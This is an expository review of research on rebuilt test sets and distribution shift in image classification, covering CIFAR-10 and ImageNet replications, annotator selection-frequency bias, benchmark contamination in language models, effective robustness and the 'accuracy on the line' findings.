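CIFAR-10 consists of 60,000 colour images, each 32 pixels square, in ten classes such as frog and ship, with 10,000 reserved for testing. The images come from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million images filed under about 75,000 search keywords. In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) built a new test set from unused Tiny Images pictures. To match the mix of keywords within each class, they traced every CIFAR-10 image back to its keyword. The most common keyword among the airplanes, for example, is "stealth bomber". One researcher took the role of the original student labellers and chose about 9,000 candidates, and another removed those that were unclear or broke the original instructions. The team then drew about 2,000 images in the original keyword proportions and removed near-copies of anything already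 in CIFAR-10.

A year later, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) extended the work to ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes. Most papers report accuracy on its 50,000 validation images, nearly all of which came from the photo-sharing site Flickr. Recht and colleagues downloaded 208,145 candidates from Flickr, starting with photos uploaded in the year after the original collection ended. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, looked at grids of 48 images and ticked those that showed a given class. At least ten workers judged each image, and the share who ticked it is its selection frequency.

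The grids also contained some of the original validation images, so the same workers rated old and new pictures. For each class, the researchers drew ten new images whose selection frequencies matched those of the old ones. They checked all 10,000 by eye and replaced any that were wrong. They ran no models on either new test set until it was finished.

Every model did worse on the new images. In the 2018 study, which covered 30 models, the neural networks lost 4 to 10 points on CIFAR-10. The 2019 study added stronger models and found drops of 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. The table shows a few of these results.

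| Benchmark | Model | Old test set | New test set | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110, a standard network | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Weakest model, not a deep network | 83.3% | 67.9% | 15.4 |
| ImageNet | Best model | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152, a standard network | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet, an early deep network | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |

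The ranking of the models hardly changed. The best CIFAR-10 model stayed first, and the best ImageNet model slipped to third, level with the new leader to one decimal place. A straight line predicts the new accuracy well from the old:

CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7%

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2%

On CIFAR-10, a model that scores 93% on the old test set should score about 84.5% on the new one, and a model that scores 97% should score about 91.2%. A gain of four percentage points on the old test set thus corresponds to a gain of almost seven on the new one.

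### Reuse, chance or different images

Recht and colleagues split the drop into three parts. Let S be the old test set and D the distribution it came from, and let S′ and D′ be their new counterparts. In terms of accuracy A (the original uses error rates),

A(S) − A(S′) = [A(S) − A(D)] + [A(D) − A(D′)] + [A(D′) − A(S′)]

The adaptivity gap, A(S) − A(D), is how much reuse of the old test set has inflated the score on it. The distribution gap, A(D) − A(D′), is the effect of any systematic difference between the old and new images. Recht and colleagues call A(D′) − A(S′) the generalization gap. Their use of the term is narrower than the one given earlier because it covers only random sampling error in the new test set.

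Sampling error can explain little of the accuracy gap between the old and new test sets. With 10,000 images, the 95% confidence interval for a model's accuracy extends at most one percentage point either way, and the 99.99% interval extends at most two.

Recht and colleagues compared models from different years because one model's scores are not enough to separate the adaptivity gap from the distribution gap. Later models had been through more rounds of tuning on the same test images. If that tuning explained their higher scores, their advantage should shrink on new images and the fitted lines should have slopes below 1, but both slopes were above 1.

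They also looked for adaptive overfitting by swapping the CIFAR-10 test images with some of the training images and retraining. If developers had fitted a design to those test images, it should do worse on the images that replaced them. A standard network called VGG scored between 93.5% and 94.0% on five such swaps, compared with 93.6% on the old test set and 84.9% on the new one. An ImageNet network also kept its accuracy on swapped images. This evidence is good but not conclusive, because developers may also have tuned their designs to the training images.

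Test-set reuse is therefore an unlikely cause of the drop, though Recht and colleagues leave open the possibility that it inflated the scores of early and late models alike by about the same amount. Comparing models from different years would not reveal this. Testing for it would require images from the original collection that had stayed hidden for years, which neither benchmark has.

Several smaller effects also failed to explain the drop in accuracy. About 800 of the old CIFAR-10 test images nearly duplicate others in the data set, mostly training images, which makes them easy. If a model gets all of these right and scores 93% overall, its accuracy on the other 92% of the images is (93 − 8)/0.92 = 92.4%, so the duplicates add only 0.6 points. Retuning a network's settings raised its accuracy on the new images from 85.3% to 85.8% at best.

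The remaining explanation is the distribution gap, but it is hard to see in the images themselves. Recht and colleagues trained networks to tell old CIFAR-10 test images from new ones, which is how developers usually approximate the distance in Ben-David and colleagues' bound. The best network was right 53.1% of the time, which is not clearly better than guessing. It had only 3,200 training images, so it may have missed a real difference. Still, anyone relying on this check would have predicted almost no drop in accuracy, but standard networks lost about eight points.

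### Slightly harder images

On ImageNet, small changes in how images were chosen had large effects on accuracy. Recht and colleagues drew two more test sets from the same Flickr candidates, with stricter rules for how many workers had to confirm that an image matched its label. All the images had correct labels.

| How they chose the new images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
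|---|---|---|
| To match the old validation images | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At least 0.7 for every image | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The ten most often ticked in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The choice of rule changes accuracy by 14 points, about the same as the gap between the best and worst post-AlexNet neural networks in the study. An ImageNet score therefore depends heavily on how easily annotators recognised the pictures, which papers rarely report.

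Recht and colleagues use a simple model to show how harder images could produce such regular drops, though they don't claim that it is the true explanation. Each image has a difficulty τ and each classifier has a skill s. The classifier gets the image right with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. If the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then

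accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

Applying the inverse function Φ⁻¹ to the accuracies on both test sets leaves two linear functions of s, so each is also a linear function of the other:

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = u · Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + v

Here u = √(σ₁² + 1)/√(σ₂² + 1) and v = (μ₁ − μ₂)/√(σ₂² + 1), where subscript 1 refers to the old test set and subscript 2 to the new one. If the new images are harder on average but vary equally in difficulty, u is 1 and every classifier's accuracy falls by the same amount on this scale.

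On the Φ⁻¹ scale, the CIFAR-10 drops are nearly uniform, at 0.45 for the best model, 0.47 for ResNet-110 and 0.50 for the weakest model. In percentage points, they differ much more (2.9, 8.3 and 15.4) because a model near 100% accuracy has few points to lose. A uniform increase in difficulty would produce a slope close to the observed 1.69, so the slope is not good evidence that better models are more robust to distribution shift. In relative terms, the best model's error rate rises more than the weakest model's. It almost triples, from 1.6% to 4.5%, while the weakest model's roughly doubles, from 16.7% to 32.1%.

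On ImageNet, AlexNet's accuracy falls by 0.31 on the Φ⁻¹ scale and the best model's by 0.36. Adaptive overfitting would make the best model fall further, but the difference is barely larger than the sampling error, and a wider spread of difficulty in the new test set would have the same effect.

### Noise in the matching

Recht and colleagues matched the selection frequencies of the new ImageNet images to those of the old ones so that the new images would be no harder. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) argue in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that this matching made the new images harder.

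A selection frequency measured with ten workers per image is only an estimate. If 60% of all workers would select an image, eight of the ten who see it may still do so by chance, giving it a measured frequency of 80%. The Flickr candidates include many unclear images, so one measured at 80% is quite likely to have a lower true frequency. This is less likely for an ImageNet image with the same measurement, because the ImageNet images had already passed a quality filter years earlier. Matching images by measured frequency therefore pairs ImageNet images with slightly worse new ones.

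Engstrom and colleagues give a formula for a simplified case in which the true selection frequencies follow a Beta(α, β) distribution among the Flickr candidates and a Beta(α + 1, β) distribution in ImageNet. (A Beta distribution is a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1.) With n workers per image, a share n/(n + α + β) of the matched set follows the ImageNet distribution, as intended, and the rest follows the distribution of the unfiltered candidates. If α and β are both 2, the rest is 29% of the matched set with ten workers per image and 9% with forty.

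Engstrom and colleagues measured the real effect by showing each image to 40 new workers. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new ones, compared with 71% and 73% in the original study, so the new images were harder to recognise. The bias also appears in the original study's data, where matching with five workers per image instead of ten increased the accuracy drop from 12 to 14 points.

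Engstrom and colleagues then estimated what the drop would have been if the two test sets had been properly matched. Reweighting the new images with the 40-worker measurements reduced the drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. A standard correction for the remaining noise in those measurements gave 4.6 points, and a fuller statistical model of the workers' judgments gave 3.6 ± 1.5. The slope of the fitted line fell to 1.01 ± 0.09, so later models no longer had a clear advantage on the new images. That range includes slopes slightly below 1, which weakens the argument against adaptive overfitting, though the estimate itself still shows no sign of it.

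The last 3.6 points may come from adaptive overfitting, a real difference between the images, or more bias of the same sort. One possible source of such bias is that the old images had satisfied both the original workers and the recent ones, while the new images had satisfied only the recent ones.

This correction makes ImageNet scores look much more repeatable, but it barely changes how robust the models look. They still lost about eight points when the pictures were slightly less clear to online workers, and the pictures models receive in real use are rarely screened for clarity.

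### Human accuracy and multiple labels

If the new images are harder for everyone, people should also be less accurate on them. For CIFAR-10, Recht and colleagues asked nine graduate students to label the 5% of images in each test set that the most models got wrong. Four students did better on the old images and five on the new, and their average accuracy was 0.8 percentage points higher on the new ones. This is only weak evidence that the new images are no harder for people, because the students labeled just 115 of them.

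*Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) describes a larger comparison that took about a year. Five people trained on the 1,000 classes, including 118 breeds of dog, and then labelled 1,000 old and 1,000 new images in random order. An answer counted as correct if it matched any label the researchers had judged correct for the image. The table gives the results for three models and the five people.

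| Who or what labelled the images | Old images | New images | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, a standard network | 84.2% | 75.7% | 8.4 |
| AdvProp, a model from 2019 | 93.6% | 88.3% | 5.3 |
| FixRes, trained on a billion Instagram images | 95.5% | 89.6% | 5.9 |
| Five people | 91.9% to 97.3% | 91.1% to 96.7% | −0.5 to 0.9 |

On the 590 classes of inanimate objects, the best person scored above 99% on both the old and new ImageNet sets, while the best model scored 95% on the old set and 89% on the new one. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) cites this result to support treating the new set as a natural distribution shift that an ideal classifier would withstand.

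All five people co-wrote the study, and three had previously reviewed labels for the same images, though they then avoided the data for six months. Each person's score also has an uncertainty of one to two points. These weaknesses could hide a small drop in human scores but are unlikely to hide one of five to eight points. The result is also consistent with the lower selection frequencies that Engstrom and colleagues measured, since a hurried worker with 48 images to check may pass over a picture that a trained person can label easily.

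In a later reply, *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) attribute the drops to the scoring. The usual ImageNet score accepts only one label per image, but many photographs show several things, such as a desk with a laptop and a mug on it. They found more than one valid label in about 48% of the new images and 16% of the old. Under the usual score, the 315 models they tested lost about 6 to 14 points. When any valid label was accepted, the models lost 0 to 11 points, and 78 of them lost less than one point. A third score, which measures how many of an image's valid labels appear among the model's top guesses, gave drops of 0 to 6 points.

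Some of this reduction may come from the labels. Anzaku and colleagues used one team's labels for the old images and another's for the new, so part of the difference between 16% and 48% could reflect how generous each team was with labels. They cite an earlier estimate, from 1,000 images of each set, of 30.0% for the old and 34.4% for the new. When Shankar and colleagues applied one labelling procedure to both sets and accepted any valid label, every model they tested still lost 5 to 8 points. Multiple labels therefore probably explain only part of the original drop.

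Rebuilding a test set with the original labelling procedure also can't show whether models have learned that procedure's quirks, because the new labels will reward the same quirks. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, used a more careful procedure to relabel the old validation images. Judged by the new labels, recent models had improved substantially less than the original labels suggested, so some of the apparent progress was specific to the old labels.

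### When the test is in the training data

Developers train language models on text from much of the public web, which may include a benchmark's questions and answers. This overlap, called contamination, can raise a score even if nobody tuned the model on the test, because the model may partly recall an answer instead of working it out. A fresh set of equally difficult questions should expose this, since recall won't help with them.

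*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced GSM1k, a new test set built to match GSM8K, a popular collection of school arithmetic problems. People wrote the new problems without help from language models and matched them to the old ones in difficulty. Several families of models, including Phi and Mistral, scored several points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. The leading models of the time, such as GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, lost little or nothing. Even the models whose scores dropped could solve many of the new problems, so they were not relying only on memorized answers.

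The uneven drops make GSM1k easier to interpret than the new ImageNet set, on which every model's score fell and the ranking held, as one would expect if the new images were harder. Harder arithmetic would also have lowered the leading models' scores on GSM1k, unless they were so close to perfect that the added difficulty made little difference. These models are now long out of date, and the GSM1k results don't show whether their successors are contaminated.

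Dated tests are a simpler check because they use only questions that first appeared after a model's training data was collected. *MathArena* (Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tests models on mathematics competitions soon after they take place. It found strong signs of contamination in scores on the 2024 AIME, an American school competition, though the best models also did well on new and harder contests. A dated test is useful only briefly, because its questions may enter the next model's training data. One year's competition may also be harder than another's, so a lower score on the newer one does not prove contamination.

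Flaws in a benchmark can also lower scores. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects. A model has to fix a bug, and automatic tests check the fix. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit and concluded that the benchmark no longer usefully measured coding ability. According to The Decoder's article *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, OpenAI found that some of the problems had been in the training data of leading models. It also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests, which reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. The rate among the other 362 may be lower, because OpenAI chose the 138 for their difficulty.

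Faulty tests can also increase the advantage a model gets from contamination. If a test accepts only the original programmers' repair, a model that has memorized that repair will pass, while one that finds a different correct repair will fail. Newly written problems would remove that advantage, but whoever writes them would still have to check that the tests accept every correct solution.

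## Comparisons of many models on naturally changed data

Every model tested lost accuracy on the rebuilt ImageNet test set, so a loss there doesn't mean a model is unusually fragile. To show that one model is more robust than others, a developer has to compare it with models that have similar accuracy on the original test set. This comparison requires scores for many models on the same test sets.

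*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) compares 204 existing ImageNet models under 213 test conditions, using about a billion predictions. Of these models, 78 were standard networks trained only on ImageNet's usual training images, 86 were intended to be robust, and most of the rest were trained on far more data. In the synthetic conditions, a program alters existing test images, for example by adding blur, artificial fog or small adversarial changes. The natural conditions use unaltered pictures from other sources, such as ImageNetV2 (the rebuilt test set), video frames, and ObjectNet, a set of pictures of objects in varied scenes.

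### Effective robustness

Suppose model A scores 80% on the ordinary test set and 75% on shifted data, while model B scores 90% and 76%. B is one point more accurate on the shifted data, but its accuracy fell by 14 points and A's by only 5. Taori and colleagues would call A more robust. Ranking models by the size of the drop can also mislead, because more accurate models often lose fewer points without any special robustness, as on the rebuilt CIFAR-10.

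Effective robustness compares each model with what its ordinary accuracy would lead one to expect:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is a model's accuracy on the ordinary test set, acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted one, and β(x) is the shifted accuracy expected of a standard model that scores x on the ordinary test. For each shift, Taori and colleagues find β by converting each accuracy a to ln(a/(1 − a)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, and then fitting a straight line to the standard models.

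If standard models that score 80% on the ordinary test usually score 68% on the shifted one, then ρ(A) = 75 − 68 = 7 points. If those that score 90% usually score 81%, then ρ(B) = 76 − 81 = −5 points.

The most accurate real model in the study was EfficientNet-L2 (NoisyStudent), which was trained with 300 million extra images from Google. It scored 88.3% on ImageNet. A standard model with that score would lose 8.6 points on ImageNetV2 and reach 79.7%. This one lost 7.5 points and reached 80.8%, so its effective robustness was 1.1 points, about an eighth of the expected drop.

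A model with positive ρ is not necessarily better, because some training methods lower accuracy on both test sets but lower ordinary accuracy more, which raises ρ. Taori and colleagues therefore also calculate relative robustness, τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f), where f′ is a model trained with the method and f is the same model without it. In one of their tests, a model gets credit only if it correctly classifies a video frame and up to 20 similar frames around it. Versions of ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial changes had an average ρ of 4.3 points on this test but an average τ of −8.5 points, so on average they did better than their low ordinary accuracy would predict but worse than the plain ResNet-50.

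### What 204 models showed

Models' accuracy on the original test set closely predicted their accuracy on the shifted data. A line relating the two accounted for practically all the variation in accuracy between standard models on ImageNetV2 and for 95% of it on ObjectNet. Most methods meant to improve robustness left models on or near this line.

Robustness to synthetic changes predicted robustness to natural ones poorly. Among the non-standard models, effective robustness to image corruptions correlated at only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. For adversarial attacks the correlation was −0.05. Some correlations were higher, such as 0.61 between corruptions and one set of video frames. But even a good correlation did not mean that training on the synthetic change would help. Performance under altered brightness had a correlation of up to 0.56 with performance on ImageNetV2,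 yet a network trained on images with altered brightness had an effective robustness of −0.3 points on ImageNetV2.

The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, though it did not always help.

| Model | Extra training data | ImageNet accuracy | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet pictures from 11,000 classes | 76.2% | 2.1 |
| ResNeXt-101 | A billion Instagram images | 85.1% | 1.5 |
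| EfficientNet-L2 | 300 million Google images | 88.3% | 1.1 |
| ResNet-101 | The same 300 million images | 79.2% | −0.2 |
| BiT-M ResNet-101 | The full ImageNet collection, with about 21,000 classes | 84.8% | −1.4 |

These are small effects, given a sampling error of up to a point on ImageNetV2.

More pictures of the same kind do not seem to lift models above the line. Taori and colleagues cut the ImageNet training set to as little as a thirty-second of its size and, in a separate experiment, cut the number of classes from 1,000 to 125. Accuracy fell in both experiments, but the models stayed on the line. More varied training data is therefore a plausible explanation for the gains in the table, but the comparison cannot confirm it because those models also differ in design and training method. Extra data of the same kind might also start to help only beyond the size of ImageNet, which these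 experiments did not test.

ImageNet-A, a natural test set containing only pictures that a particular ResNet-50 got wrong, behaved quite differently. Models with lower ImageNet accuracy than ResNet-50 did little better than guessing on it, while above that level each additional point on ImageNet came with at least eight on ImageNet-A. Selecting pictures by one model's mistakes had made the test very hard for that model and weaker ones, but newer models quickly improved on it. Taori and colleagues cite a similar case in language, where the best model scored 59% on a filtered test of common sense when the test came out. Two months later a new model, BERT, scored 86%, about the same as a human expert.

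### Accuracy on the line

The results above concern ImageNet or similar datasets. Miller, Taori and colleagues (*Accuracy on the Line*, 2021) tested whether the same regularity holds on other datasets. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods and random forests to deep networks, and compared each model's ID and OOD accuracy.

Their real-world shifts came from WILDS, a collection by Koh and colleagues. In FMoW-WILDS, models identify what a satellite image shows. The training images date from 2002 to 2013 and the OOD images from 2016 to 2018, and a model's score is its accuracy in the region where it does worst. In iWildCam-WILDS, models identify the animal in a photograph from an automatic camera, and the OOD photographs come from cameras not used for the training data. The table gives R², the share of the variation in OOD accuracy that a straight line accounts for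 on the Φ⁻¹ scale used earlier for the rebuilt test sets.

| Training data | OOD data | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, another rebuilt test set | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same classes, with pictures from ImageNet | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 0.990 |
| FMoW-WILDS | Later years, worst region | 0.984 |
| iWildCam-WILDS, models pretrained on ImageNet | New cameras | 0.881 |
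| iWildCam-WILDS, models trained from scratch | New cameras | 0.536 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with random noise of equal strength in every direction | 0.44 |

On CIFAR-10, changing a model's settings, training it for longer or giving it more data of the same kind moved it along the line but not off it. Miller and colleagues found the same on four other shifts, including the satellite images. A developer facing such a shift can choose the model with the best ordinary test score. The relationship is weaker for the wildlife models trained from scratch, where an R² of 0.536 leaves almost half of the variation unexplained.

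In these experiments, OOD accuracy was often far below ID accuracy but still easy to predict from it. Ben-David and colleagues' bound does not predict this pattern, since it only limits how far OOD accuracy can fall.

Miller and colleagues show how this could happen in a simple case. Each of two equally common classes forms a round cloud of points in d dimensions, centred on μ or −μ, with spread σ. A linear rule with weights θ, scaled to length 1, is right with probability Φ(θ·μ/σ). In the new data, the centres move to αμ + βΔ and its mirror image, where Δ is a random direction, and the spread becomes γσ. Substituting these into the formula gives

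Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = (α/γ) Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + (β/γσ) θ·Δ

In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed one. The last term therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, and all linear rules fall close to one line with slope α/γ. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a rule with 95% ID accuracy would have about 87.5% OOD accuracy, and one with 80% would have about 72%.

The argument holds only if the rule is chosen without knowledge of Δ. An adversary who picks Δ after seeing the rule can make the last term large, and pretraining on other data can make it positive if those data contain information about the shift. The shape of the clouds also matters. Real images vary much more in some directions than in others, and adding equal noise in every direction changes that shape. When Miller and colleagues instead gave the noise the same pattern of variation as the CIFAR-10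 images, R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93.

The clearest exception among the real-world shifts was Camelyon17-WILDS, the tumour task described earlier. Models with about 95% accuracy at the original hospitals scored anywhere from 50%, which is chance level, to 95% at the new one, so a hospital could not have relied on ordinary test scores to choose among them. The spread persisted when Miller and colleagues averaged ten training runs of each model, so the 70.3% that Koh and colleagues reported for a new hospital is best read as one value from a very wide range. Varying the training images more aggressively reduced the spread but did not remove it. The spread may also arise because tissue images from the same slide or hospital resemble one another, which leaves the test set with fewer independent cases than its size suggests. In a simulation with CIFAR-10, near-copies in the test set made OOD scores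 more erratic.

### Memorised errors in the training labels

On Camelyon17, ID accuracy was a poor predictor of OOD accuracy. The relation can also reverse, so that models with better ID accuracy have worse OOD accuracy. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) produced this reversal in *Accuracy on the wrong line* by combining wrong labels with a shortcut.

They used a version of the satellite data in which the region was correlated with the correct answer, and they corrupted each label with 50% probability. They trained more than 400 networks and tested them on the original OOD images, which lacked the added correlation. Among networks that had fit every training label, including the wrong ones, higher ID accuracy went with lower OOD accuracy. With clean labels, the relation was positive despite the added correlation. It was also positive, though weaker, for networks that trained on the noisy labels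 but did not fit them all, for example because training stopped early.

A model cannot use features that predict the correct label to memorise a wrong one, so it has to put weight on irrelevant features. This may do little harm on ID data, where the effects of those features tend to cancel out. If a shift changes many of them in ways that push the model towards wrong answers, the effects add up.

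Suppose a model answers "yes" when its score is above 0, and it correctly gives one example a score of 2. The model also puts a weight of 0.1 on each of 100 irrelevant features, and in the new data each feature shifts by an average of 0.5 in the direction that lowers the score. The score falls by 100 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 5 points, to −3, and the answer becomes "no". With only 20 such features, the score would fall to 1 and the answer would still be right.

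Sanyal and colleagues turn this into a lower limit on the error. If n irrelevant features have weights between τ and M in size, the shift has an average strength γ against those weights, each feature's random variation is at most σ, and no correct "yes" has an ID score above C, then a correct "yes" becomes wrong with a probability of at least

1 − exp[−n(τγ − C/n)² / (2σ²M²)]

as long as C is no larger than nτγ. (The symbols τ and γ have new meanings here.) In the example with 100 features, and with σ = 1 and C = 2, the limit is 98.9%.

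In simulations with 300 features, of which only one was relevant, larger training sets with noisy labels raised in-distribution accuracy but lowered out-of-distribution accuracy, because they contained more wrong labels to memorise. With clean labels, larger training sets raised both.

These experiments show that a reversal can happen, but not how often it does. Few real data sets have close to 50% label noise, and Sanyal and colleagues added both the noise and the shortcut themselves. The results give developers who suspect that many labels are wrong a reason to stop training before the model fits every label.

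### What an average can hide

A benchmark can also show accuracy on the line because its shift never makes the shortcut harmful. In the earlier example of cows and camels, suppose the background correctly indicates the animal in 95% of training images and 90% of new ones. Models that rely on the background do better on both sets than models that rely on the animal, and the shortcut can't be detected from the scores. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites a theoretical analysis by Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues that recommends prioritizing data sets where accuracy on the line fails. Such data sets are useful for testing methods against shortcuts, but because they are chosen for this failure, they can't be used to estimate how common harmful shortcuts are.

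Even where the line holds on average, it may fail for many of the individual cases. Salaudeen and colleagues developed a method called OODSelect to find them:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the ID data and measure each one's ID accuracy.
2. Record which OOD examples each model gets right.
3. Choose a number S, and search for the S examples on which accuracy has the lowest possible correlation with ID accuracy across the models.

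There are far too many possible subsets to check them all. The program therefore gives each example j a weight sⱼ between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights by gradient descent to minimise

corr(ID accuracy, weighted OOD accuracy) + λ(S − Σsⱼ)²

The second term keeps the total weight close to S, and λ sets how strictly it does so. The table shows the largest subsets for which Salaudeen and colleagues report a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

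| OOD data | Correlation on all examples | Size of subset | Share of examples | Correlation on subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.85 | 55,000 | 77% | −0.46 |
| Online comments | 0.98 | 25,000 | 47% | −0.96 |
| Tumour slides, hospital 5 | 0.80 | 60,000 | 41% | −0.62 |
| Animals at a new camera site | 0.89 | 1,500 | 25% | −0.40 |
| Sketches of objects | 0.81 | 250 | 6% | −0.30 |

The 0.80 for tumour slides seems to conflict with the scatter that Miller and colleagues found. But Salaudeen and colleagues' rank correlation, which is less sensitive to a few very weak models, was only 0.48 for the same hospital.

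In the chest X-ray task, a model decides whether an X-ray shows any abnormality. Salaudeen and colleagues trained 1,800 models on four public collections and tested them on a fifth, MIMIC-CXR, with 71,433 images. On the full set, models with higher ID accuracy also had higher OOD accuracy. On a subset of 10,000 images, the correlation between the two accuracies was −0.99, and it stayed clearly negative for subsets of up to 55,000. (For that largest subset, their table gives −0.46 and their graph −0.60.) They report that models which were better overall did worse on patients with conditions of the pleura, the lining around the lungs, and on those with an enlarged central chest area. However, one group of pleural conditions appeared in 68% of images in the subset and 61% in the whole collection, so this is only part of how the subset differs from the whole.

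A correlation gives the direction of a trend but not its size. Suppose a weak model is 70% accurate on the 77% of images in the subset and 50% accurate on the rest, while a strong model is 68% accurate on the subset and 70% accurate on the rest. Overall accuracy is then 65.4% for the weak model and 68.5% for the strong one. Many hospitals would still prefer the strong model, despite its slightly lower accuracy on most images.

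### Could the search create its own result?

A search for subsets where better models do worse may find them even when no shortcut exists. Suppose model A is right on 80% of images and model B on 70%, and their mistakes are independent. A is right and B is wrong on 24% of the images. Removing those images leaves 76% of the data, on which A's accuracy is 74% and B's is 92%. The large size of such a subset is therefore, by itself, weak evidence of a shortcut.

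If the mistakes were random, though, new models would not repeat the pattern. Salaudeen and colleagues ran their search with 60% of the models, used another 20% to choose among the results, and calculated the final correlations on the remaining 20%. In the chest X-ray task, they searched with some network families and tested on others, which weakened the correlations but did not change the conclusion. Random subsets had about the same positive correlation as the whole collection. These checks make it unlikely that chance mistakes by particular models caused the reversal.

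These results do not rule out every other explanation. The search and the final test used different models but the same images. The results therefore show how similar models behave on these X-rays, but they do not show that anyone could pick out new X-rays on which better models do worse.

Besides shortcuts, wrong labels could also cause the negative correlation, because a better model is more likely to give the true answer and be marked wrong. Salaudeen and colleagues argue against this explanation because the correlation was usually near zero on the images that models most often got wrong. It was near zero for the 1,000 hardest chest X-rays, but −0.44 for the 7,500 hardest, so wrong labels or general difficulty may explain part of the result. Salaudeen and colleagues also selected the images that looked least like the training data, but this did not reveal the negative correlations, so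 a check for unusual inputs would probably miss these cases.

The reversal on held-out models is still good evidence that an average trend does not apply to every kind of case. Anyone choosing a model for a particular group of patients needs to know its accuracy on that group, ideally with the group defined before anyone sees the scores.

### Models trained on much of the web

Miller and colleagues found that pretraining, or first training a model on another, usually larger data set, can move the model off the line, depending on the task. Networks pretrained on ImageNet and then trained further on CIFAR-10 or the satellite images had better ID and OOD accuracy but stayed on the same line as networks trained from scratch. On the wildlife photographs, the pretrained networks followed a different line. One conjecture is that ImageNet shows animals and objects from many angles, which helps with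 a camera in a new position but not with satellite images, which are all taken from above.

Networks that skipped the further training behaved differently. ImageNet's classes cover those of CIFAR-10, so Miller and colleagues could give CIFAR-10 pictures directly to ImageNet networks. These lost less accuracy on the rebuilt test set than the usual line predicts, as one would expect of models that had not adapted to the original CIFAR-10. They still lost some, which suggests that the rebuilt set is also somewhat harder for current models. (Further training on the task can remove part of this advantage, as trials of training methods have found.)

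CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, made it common to use a model on a new task without further training. It was trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images from the web. It classifies a picture by comparing it with a written description of each class and choosing the best match, so it needs no labelled examples of the task. Its developers, Radford and colleagues, reported that it could match a standard ImageNet network on ImageNet and lose far less accuracy on sketches, artistic renditions and unusual photographs. Its advantage was smaller on CIFAR-10, where Miller and colleagues found two CLIP models only slightly above the usual line.

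CLIP differs from earlier models in both its training data and its use of language. Language is not necessary for this kind of gain, since the ImageNet networks in the CIFAR-10 test learned without captions and were further above the line than CLIP. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) varied the training data and the use of captions separately. They concluded that the diversity of the data was the main source of CLIP's robustness and that language supervision contributed little or nothing.

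Diverse training data could help a model either by teaching it features that work on unfamiliar kinds of picture or by including the kinds of picture in the test. Taori and colleagues had trouble telling these effects apart on ImageNet-R, a test set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet's classes. Some models trained on very large collections had effective robustness of up to 29 points on it, far more than on ImageNetV2. But a training set of a billion Instagram images may well include many paintings and sculptures, and Taori and colleagues could not find out how many.

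Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested this explanation for CLIP. They removed images that closely resembled the test images from a web-scale training set, until the set was no more similar to the test images than ImageNet's training set is. A CLIP model trained on the remaining images lost accuracy on some tests but still did well overall, so close matches cannot explain most of its performance. In 2024, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues separated natural photographs from renditions, such as sketches, and found that a significant part of CLIP's performance on renditions came from training on them. The two results are compatible, because removing the closest matches to a sketch of a dog leaves many other sketches in the training set.

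For such models, "out-of-distribution" has no clear meaning. Miller and colleagues still call the task's own training set ID even when a model has never used it. Salaudeen and colleagues ran models that combine vision and language, without further training, on the subsets where ordinary models had shown a negative correlation, and found a positive one, at 0.62 or higher on the five data sets for which they give figures. They warn against reading this as robustness, because both the ID and the OOD images may be new to these models, or both may have been in their training data.

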